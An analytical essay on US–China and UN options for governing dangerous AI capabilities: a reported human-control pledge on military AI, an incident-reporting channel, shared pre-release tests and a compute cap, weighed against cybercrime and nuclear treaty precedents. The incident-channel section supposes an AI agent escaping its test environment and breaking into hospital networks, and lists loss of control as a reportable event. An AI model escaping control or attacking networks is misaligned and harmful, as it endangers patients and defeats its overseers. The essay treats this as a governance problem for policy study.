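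Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), was vaguer. It reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it doesn't mention a military pledge.

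Bessent's description also leaves the scope unclear. In one sentence he applied the pledge to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", and the second wording would allow much more automation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. A foreign government could hardly check compliance, since an officer who approves every computer suggestion within seconds is still technically involved.

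These accounts do not mention a separate session of the dialogue, any agreed tests or a working channel, so the public result of November is a spoken pledge that only one side has described. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The two governments were also still competing hard. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

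In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum hosted at Stanford University, one contributor argues that China fears powerful American hacking systems that it cannot buy and may not be able to stop. This gives China an interest in agreements on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication. But China also sees AI agents as a chance to overtake the United States, so it is likely to want both rules and rapid development.

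### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN includes nearly every government but has taken a modest role in governing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, which reports on AI's effects, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the subject. Neither can make binding rules, and both exclude military AI. The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

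The panel could still help treaty negotiators if it gave governments a shared account of which capabilities are dangerous. The UN's expert group on cybercrime is not an encouraging precedent, but AI experts would at least have new evidence to examine each year.

### An incident channel

If an AI agent at a Chinese company escaped its test environment and started breaking into hospital networks in Ohio, American officials would probably suspect a deliberate attack. A call from Beijing identifying the software and explaining how to stop it could protect the hospitals and might prevent retaliation.

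An incident channel does well on most of the assessment questions. It fills a gap, the two most important countries are already involved, and it can work with only two members. Neither side has to give up any technology. The danger of abuse is fairly small, though a government could send a false alert to spread blame or ask questions mainly to learn about a rival's systems.

The weak point is that the two governments have not published a definition of an incident. A phone line without defined jobs depends on the goodwill of whoever answers. The round-the-clock contact points under the cybercrime treaties are among the most successful parts of that system, but each has defined jobs, such as getting data preserved.

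A binding version could require governments to report a few events: an AI system breaking into foreign networks without instructions, the theft of a very capable model, or a loss of control that the developer cannot quickly reverse. It would need a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, and a promise not to treat a report as an admission of guilt. Each government would also have to make companies report to it first, since a company that has lost control of its software has good reasons to keep quiet.

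A close precedent is the 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accident that might cause a nuclear weapon to explode. It took effect the day they signed it. A similar agreement on AI could follow within a year or two if both presidents wanted it, without waiting for forty ratifications.

The duty would be hard to enforce, because a government that hid an incident might never be caught. But a state that received no warning would lose little by joining, so the risk of cheating is a much weaker objection to this duty than to a cap. The case for the channel would weaken if the two governments could not agree during 2027 on even one type of event to report.

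### Common tests before release

States could promise that any developer on their territory will run certain tests before releasing a highly capable model. This is harder than it sounds, and governments will probably need to use voluntary tests for a few years before they can agree to a binding version.

Governments could most easily agree on tests of whether an AI system helps people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, because hardly any government wants the public to have that help. Tests of hacking ability would be harder to agree on, since both countries value that ability for their own agencies. A common test would also show each country how far the other had got.

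The tests can be dangerous, because a good test of whether an AI model can help build a biological weapon contains questions and correct answers that a weapon maker would want. States might therefore share methods and standards but keep the questions secret. Each state would then have to trust that the other's questions were difficult enough.

A duty to test systems before release also wouldn't cover systems that are never released. A developer could use a dangerous model inside the company for months, and an army might never release its models. If negotiators copied the research and national security exemptions in the Council of Europe AI Convention, the duty would cover consumer products much better than the most worrying systems. They could close part of this gap by requiring companies to test powerful models before using them internally.

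The cybercrime record is more helpful on how to begin. The Council of Europe issued recommendations for years before it wrote the Budapest Convention, and many countries copied the convention's offences into their own laws without joining it. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities could spread in the same way. If American and Chinese institutes ran the same test on one openly available model and compared results, they would learn whether they interpreted the test the same way, without having to reveal anything secret.

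States could turn this into a duty once the results were reliably consistent. The duty should name the risks and require testing, and an annex that experts can update should list the tests. Verification would still be necessary, because a developer could test one model and release another. Baker and colleagues' methods are partly meant to solve this problem by confirming which model produced which results.

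Governments that agree on tests would still have to agree on what to do when a model fails one. They could realistically promise to run a test and tell the other side that it took place. But promising to withhold a profitable model because it failed is much closer to accepting a cap, and governments would resist it for the same reasons they would resist a cap.

### A binding cap on training

A cap on the number of calculations in a training run is the clearest of the three commitments on paper. That number means the same thing in Washington and Beijing, unlike "extremism" or "incident". A cap would also fill a gap, because no treaty limits the size of a training run.

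However, a cap on training computation is only a proxy for what worries states, and it becomes a worse one over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that continued, a training run two years after negotiators set the cap would achieve what would have taken 36 times as much computation when they set it. If the cap took as long to enter into force as the UN Cybercrime Convention is taking, it would be far too loose by then, unless the treaty lowered it automatically or let a technical body adjust it.

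The United States and China would both have to join, and neither has shown any sign of accepting a cap. An agreement could start with a few members, since only a few countries have the chips, but each member would worry about the countries outside it. The worst problem is cheating. A state that stopped at the cap for a year could lose its lead before it found out that its rival had not stopped, and the methods for detecting violations are not ready.

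Judging by the cybercrime treaty negotiations, a cap on dangerous AI capabilities would probably fail, because it would bind states in an area where they have so far accepted only voluntary norms or insisted on exemptions.

Supporters reasonably reply that states should build the means of verification before they need them. Finke doubts that members could physically stop one another, and expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation is a weak safeguard when the capabilities being limited are so valuable. If pilot projects showed over the next few years that inspectors could reliably account for the computing in a large data centre, the main technical objection would be much weaker. The United States and China could each run such a trial at one site without accepting any limit.

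### Where the cybercrime record may mislead

All three forecasts could be too pessimistic, because nearly two hundred governments are involved in making cybercrime law, while dangerous AI capabilities currently involve very few. Two presidents can reach in an afternoon the kind of agreement that eluded a committee in Vienna for five days. An agreement between two countries may also not need a vote in a legislature, but a later president can usually abandon it just as easily.

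Fear can also speed up negotiations, and cybercrime has never frightened governments as much as nuclear weapons have. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union was slow to tell its neighbours. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it was in force by the end of October. Only three states had to consent for it to take effect, and it required little beyond prompt information. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons remained voluntary.

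The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a similar effect. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. Baker and colleagues cite the crisis as evidence that rivals can cooperate deeply and fairly quickly when they face a threat that large.

But the test ban covered only explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. The two governments, though badly frightened, could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so those stayed legal and continued for decades. A serious AI accident might produce an incident treaty within months, but it would not by itself give inspectors a way to find a hidden data centre.

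Governments would also have to fear the same thing. Finke's plan assumes that they would see AI as they saw nuclear war in the 1960s. In late 2026, Xi spoke of human control, while American officials spoke of keeping their lead. An accident that each government blamed on the other could just as well make both speed up.
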